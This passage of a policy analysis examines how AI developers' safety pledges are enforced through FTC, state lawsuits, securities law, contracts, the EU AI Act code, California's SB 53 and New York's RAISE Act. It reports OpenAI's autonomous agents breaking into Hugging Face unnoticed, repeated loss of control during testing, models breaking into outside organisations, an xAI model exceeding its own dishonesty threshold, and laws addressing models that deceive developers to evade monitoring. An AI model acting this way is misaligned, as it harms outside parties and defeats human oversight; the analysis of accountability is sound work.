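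The FTC doesn't seem to have brought a public case over either set of White House promises. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The omission doesn't reduce the FTC's powers, but it gives little reason to expect a case soon.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Every state has its own consumer protection law, usually similar to section 5, so a state attorney general can act even if the FTC doesn't. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit has ten counts and seeks damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total penalty would depend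 on how the court counts violations. If it counted 100,000 misled users separately, the maximum would be $1 billion, but it might count a misleading advertisement as one violation, however many users saw it.

Florida's suit also comes closest to testing a specific safety pledge. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of its computing power over four years to controlling AI smarter than humans. The state alleges that OpenAI actually devoted 1% to 2%, much of it on old and weak chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

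A pledge with a number is much easier to test than a pledge to "empower" somebody, but the parties can still argue about what the percentage refers to. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", which would be only 2% of its total if that total later grew tenfold. Florida's figure could therefore mean that OpenAI badly broke its promise or that it roughly kept it. The state must also connect the pledge to consumers, and a parent choosing a chatbot for homework may never have heard of it.

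On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, as Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports. They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states coordinated the suits but filed them separately. Including Florida's suit, nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims and could rule differently.

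According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the lawsuits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The suits cite the unfulfilled computing pledge as one part of a false appearance of safety, along with the app's age rating and the company's largely abandoned nonprofit status. A state could therefore win without a court deciding whether OpenAI broke the pledge. Iowa's suit has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

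The states had already taken notice of that testing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) told the company to preserve its documents because it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the break-in until it showed it could run them safely, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

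California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure, isolated environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI also failed to follow its own internal policies. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has said it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

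No court has ruled on these allegations, but many of them concern facts that records could settle, such as whether anyone was watching the agents on a particular night. An attorney general can demand those records, while the researchers who scored the 2023 promises could use only what companies had published. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state complains that the company otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

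California also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance. To win this claim, the state must show that the company's conduct unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, but it doesn't need to prove that OpenAI made a false statement. A court could then order OpenAI to remove the danger, for example by testing certain models only on machines with no route to the internet. That would do more for safety than a fine, although a judge would need expert help to write the order and check that OpenAI obeyed it.

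OpenAI has said little in public about these legal theories. When a coalition of attorneys general began a broader investigation in June, a spokesperson said the company was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

### Misleading investors

Securities fraud law applies to private companies too, but usually only a few investors can sue them. Once a company's shares trade publicly, many thousands of people may have a claim, and a fall in the share price shows roughly how much they lost.

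If a listed company makes a false safety claim in a blog post, investors who sue must generally prove that the claim was material, that it was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, that they relied on the claim, and that it caused their loss. Courts often presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market. If a material false claim appears in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, buyers of those shares can win compensation without proving that the company intended to mislead them.

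Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is such a document. The company went public on 19 November with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to another Associated Press report, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Suppose a company making an offering of that size wrote that outside evaluators had full access to its models, when it had never given them any. If the truth came out and the shares fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. The company could reduce that amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall, but the liability would still be a far greater threat than a first order from the FTC.

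In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the Brazilian mining company Vale over what it had told investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. No investor or regulator seems to have brought a similar case over an AI safety pledge.

The risk of being sued encourages companies to warn investors about dangers and promise them little. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the disclosures include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that such a company has no safe choice, because describing the danger frankly gives its opponents an official document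 to quote, and understating it may lead investors to claim later that the company misled them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A group of nonprofits suing several developers, including Anthropic, quoted an amendment Anthropic filed on 10 November, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

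Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Investors who have read that would have difficulty claiming later that they expected the company to pause alone. Securities law can therefore discourage companies from making false promises, but it can also make it safer for them to withdraw real ones.

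Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. If a developer dropped a promised safety test, released its model early and saw its shares rise, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

Shareholders have another option at Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, and shareholders can sue over this duty. In a listed company, a group with $2 million of shares can bring the suit, which a safety-minded fund could easily afford. The fund would probably lose unless the directors had barely considered safety, because the law gives them wide discretion over how to balance these interests.

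### Contracts and government purchasing

A government could make a pledge enforceable by writing it into a purchase contract in precise terms. For example, an agency buying a chatbot could require an outside red team to test every new version, with a report due before the agency's staff use that version.

If the supplier skipped the test, the agency could claim damages or cancel the contract. If the supplier knowingly made a false claim that the test had taken place in order to get paid, it could also owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. Employees who know about the fraud can bring such a case themselves and keep a share of the money. The Justice Department has used the law against contractors that misstated their cybersecurity, including the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, which agreed to pay $9 million in 2022.

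No known case of this kind has involved an AI safety pledge. The method works only on companies that want to sell to the government, but it is probably the simplest way for a president to make pledges enforceable without Congress.

In the best-known dispute over such contracts so far, the government punished a developer for insisting on safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critical commentary, traces the administration's feud with Anthropic to the company's attempt to limit how the military could use Claude. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the Defense Department then tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Whatever the merits of Anthropic's limits, other suppliers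 could see that they might lose government business if they insisted on safeguards.

### Suits by private parties

People harmed by AI can sue without relying on a pledge. The campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. Duball, citing Wired, reports that they accuse OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and argue that its agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. Claimants under that law can seek compensation and an injunction, but they must show that the access was unauthorised and caused them a loss. The law also requires that a person acted "knowingly", which will be difficult to prove if OpenAI's staff didn't know what the agents were doing.

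A pledge could be more useful in a negligence case. The claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care and caused the harm. If most large developers have promised to monitor models during testing, a lawyer can argue that a reasonable developer does so. Courts generally let a jury consider a company's own rules without treating them as the legal standard. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", but a claimant could still use it as evidence. One drawback is that a company can leave claimants with less evidence by promising nothing.

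The same two groups of lawyers also represent the nonprofits whose suit quotes Anthropic's filing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, five of the six companies behind the accord. The nonprofits want an injunction rather than money. They argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems, and cite years of warnings from the companies' executives. In effect, the suit asks a court to restrain the companies because of the danger they warned about, whether or not they kept their promises.

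In 2002, California's supreme court let an activist sue Nike under the state's unfair competition law over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Voters tightened the law in 2004, so private claimants must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge to supervise five very complex companies.

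### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

The US government's most forceful action against a frontier developer didn't rely on a pledge. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026).

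On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access too. Lawfare reports that both models became available again on 1 July.

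Two weeks after the export controls, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called the restriction "bad news". OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

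The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but didn't publish it. In early November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a website on law and national security, says the president couldn't lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

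Critics on the left and right think the government created a licensing system anyway. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted the same result when Trump signed the order and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

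The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other law, and Congress exempted most decisions under that law from the usual court review of agency actions. Just Security's confidence in the courts therefore applies better to a formal licensing rule than to export controls. A judge also can't strike down a restriction if the company accepts it without suing, as OpenAI did.

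"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back until the government agreed to a wider release. It is less certain that the term describes the whole industry. The public evidence covers a few models from two companies over about a month, and doesn't show that every frontier developer now waits for permission. A normal licence also has published conditions, an application process and a penalty for releasing a product without approval, none of which is visible here.

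Many of the critics object more to the procedure than to the power itself. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Transformer reports that Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer itself calls the current system arbitrary and suspects that the feud over military uses was the real motive.

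The administration could use the same leverage to enforce the accord. A signatory that hadn't hired an auditor by the end of December might worry that officials would delay its next model, and that worry could be more effective than any penalty written into the text. But with the framework secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had delayed a model because it was dangerous, because its developer had broken a promise, or because they disliked the company.

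## How have laws turned promises into duties?

The EU, California and New York have laws that build on the safety frameworks developers first promised voluntarily. The EU sets duties in law and offers a voluntary code as one way to meet them. California lets large developers write their own safety rules and can fine them for breaking those rules, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, and the Trump administration wants to override the state laws.

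### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply. The code has three chapters, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models.

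Under the transparency chapter, a provider documents its model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions not to copy their pages. The safety and security chapter is close to what companies promised at Seoul. A provider writes a safety framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, tests its models against that level and reports serious incidents. It must also send the framework and a report on each model to the EU AI Office, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

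A company can refuse to sign the code, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it. Signing affects only how the company shows that it has met them.

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

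Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reports. If he is right about the scope, signatories have accepted some obligations that no statute imposes. Meta must still comply with the Act.

A company that signs the code gets a more predictable regulator. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which should mean less paperwork for them. For example, a signatory that tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks can show that it used the code's method, while a company that hasn't signed must first persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

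A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, whereas following the code only gives it evidence of compliance. The Act treats codes as a stopgap until recognised standards bodies have written standards for these models. In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission approved the code and also enforces these duties. It would have trouble justifying a fine for a company that had followed every measure in the code.

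### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

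By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had not announced a fine for any developer. It had started by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and notes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

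In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

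Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its scope clause excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing. But the Act also requires companies to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of models with systemic risk, which would mean little if the Act excluded everything before release. The Commission's case would probably be easier if the agents ran on a version of a model that the company already sold in Europe. If the companies win this dispute, the EU's strictest rules for models will not cover the kind of incident that has worried governments most in 2026.

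### California's SB 53, step by step

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A large frontier developer has to do the following:

1. Publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally.
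2. Follow that framework. If the developer changes it materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
3. Publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
4. Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
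5. Send the same office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. These are confidential.
6. Let employees who work on these risks report serious dangers or breaches of the law without retaliation, and give them an anonymous channel for doing so.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't publish a required document, doesn't report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework.

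An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, causes a catastrophe, or involves a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody.

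### The same release under two frameworks

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will spend 15 working days testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and that the developer won't release the model until the testing is finished. A rival then announces a launch, and the developer's executives release their model on the sixth day of testing. In a public report, they state that the developer followed its framework.

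The company has probably committed two violations, one by breaking its framework and one by making a false statement about it. The maximum penalty is $2 million. The attorney general could prove the case with the laboratory's contract and the release date, and an employee on the testing team could legally tell investigators about both.

Now suppose the framework promises only "appropriate external testing in light of the model's risk profile", and the developer releases the same model after the same six days. To win, the attorney general would have to show that six days was not "appropriate", and the company would find an expert to testify that it was. The company could probably defend the statement in its public report too, by saying it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The public faces the same danger in both cases, but only the company that made a precise promise is likely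 to be fined.

The first company could also have changed its framework on day five to cut testing from 15 days to five. It would have had 30 days to publish the change, so it could have argued that it broke no rule even if the public learned of it weeks after the release.

The fine would not deter many companies either. If releasing the model nine working days early was worth $30 million, a company certain to be fined $2 million would still be $28 million better off. Its executives would probably worry more about bad publicity or losing a large customer.

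xAI provides a real example of how a number can expose a company. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks such policies. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anybody could judge that defence, because xAI had published the threshold.

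### The complaints so far

No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of at least three violations in 2026. Two of those disputes show how a framework's wording affects the case.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at that level, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also conceded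 that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's own document, using evidence about the model that came mostly from OpenAI.

The September complaint is more straightforward. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. Under it, the company rates each new model from tier one to tier three for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The reports on its next three major releases contained no such ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points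 out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

On the published evidence, the second complaint looks stronger than the first, because readers can check whether a report includes a rating. Ratings for four dangers are missing for each of three models, 12 in all. If a court counted each missing rating as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million, or $3 million if it counted each model once. OpenAI may have made the ratings without publishing them. The dispute would then be about how much a public summary has to include.

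The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not said whether he is investigating either complaint. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. When he sued in November, the title page of his complaint cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

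Those laws may suit the case better, partly because the narrow definition of an incident matters less under them. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its risky practices. That could cost the company far more than $1 million per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified. SB 53 could still come up, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

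### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act started out quite different from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, and her compromise with its sponsor used much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

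Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, as in California, but they will have only 72 hours to report an incident. IAPP notes that the maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature first passed.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the safety rules | AI Act, with the code as one way to comply | The company's own framework, on subjects listed in the law | The same, plus any rules the regulator adds |
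| Who sees the framework | AI Office | The public | The public |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
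| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

New York's new office may be the most important difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. If those powers extend to what a framework must contain, New York could require a real testing period or a stopping rule without new legislation. California's attorney general can only enforce what each company has written in its framework.

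South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties come from the law, so a Korean company can't escape them by writing a weaker policy. But the Act doesn't require companies to publish a framework, and it doesn't punish them for breaking one, so Naver's Seoul commitments, for example, are still voluntary. Enforcement is also weak for now because the fines are small and the Act has a grace period.

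### The fight in Washington

Several senators want federal duties too. On 24 September 2026, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A company that broke the rules for 100 days could owe $25 million for a single violation, so delay would cost much more than under SB 53. On 29 September, while Trump and six companies were signing the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked an attempt to require safety reviews.

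The timing helped each side make its case. Supporters of a law could point out that the accord has no penalty and that a company can abandon it whenever a rival pulls ahead. Opponents saw the accord as evidence that companies would act without a law. David Sacks had also argued that compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, and many Republicans worry about losing ground to China. Not every company opposes legislation, though. Sam Altman called for federal regulation on 14 September, the day the Midas Project's second complaint became public.

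Anthropic had drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. They had a point about the licences, because a company could hire a friendly evaluator. The court requirement is easier to defend. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without first convincing a judge, and a company would reasonably want protection from a repeat. However, a dangerous model could spread during the court case, particularly if its developer published the weights.

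The leaked bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. The White House's recommendations to Congress included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards, according to Gallagher.

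The case for one national law is that a developer releases the same model in every state and shouldn't have to comply with fifty different laws. This is a good argument, but it is weaker against the California and New York laws alone, because New York copied much of California's text and the remaining differences are manageable. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well. Both states also allow federal incident-reporting rules to replace their own if the federal rules are good enough.

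States can argue that they would give up binding rules and get nothing in exchange. A federal law with the same duties and higher fines would answer that objection, but the White House's March proposal would leave most American developers subject only to their voluntary promises and general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence.

### Will companies promise less?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives the company a reason to write weaker rules. For example, a lawyer at a large developer could reasonably advise replacing "will test for 15 days" with "will test as appropriate".

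The best evidence that this happens comes from Anthropic. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law rather than submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where breaking them is not automatically a violation of the law. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so hostility to the law doesn't explain the choice. OpenAI also keeps its main safety policy separate from the document it wrote for regulators.

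Other cases are less clear. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but its executives blamed competition, and the promise was not in the legal document. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have meant a ruinous delay. He didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure, but his account shows that a strict promise can push a company to distort its testing even when no regulator is involved.

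Laws have also required developers to do more than they had promised. A large developer that had published nothing now has to publish a framework covering ten subjects, and it can't simply withdraw that framework when a rival releases a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which have no category of their own in the company's voluntary policy. These, along with cyber offence and the weapons category, are the four risks that signatories to the EU's code have to assess. OpenAI probably included the first two because someone outside the company drew up the list.

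So companies do have an incentive to promise less, though the evidence comes from a few companies and largely from one campaign group. The remedy is for the law to set minimum content for frameworks, so that a company gains nothing by leaving out the hard commitments. SB 53, for instance, requires a framework to describe the company's approach to outside testing, but that approach could involve very little of it. A minimum could guarantee outside testers a set amount of time and access, make the company name a result that would stop a release, and delay any weakening of the framework until the public has had notice of it, while leaving companies free to promise more.

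Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for politicians to know which standards are best. Ball is probably right about the technical details, but a law can require a stopping rule and leave the choice of test to a body that can update it every few months.

In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, so companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. The EU's code is the closest existing equivalent for frontier models, although it still lets each signatory decide how much risk is acceptable.

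A minimum standard has to come before the audits, or at least alongside them. Gallagher expects an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably pass the company, because the framework is easy to meet. The outside auditors in the White House accord could have the same problem.
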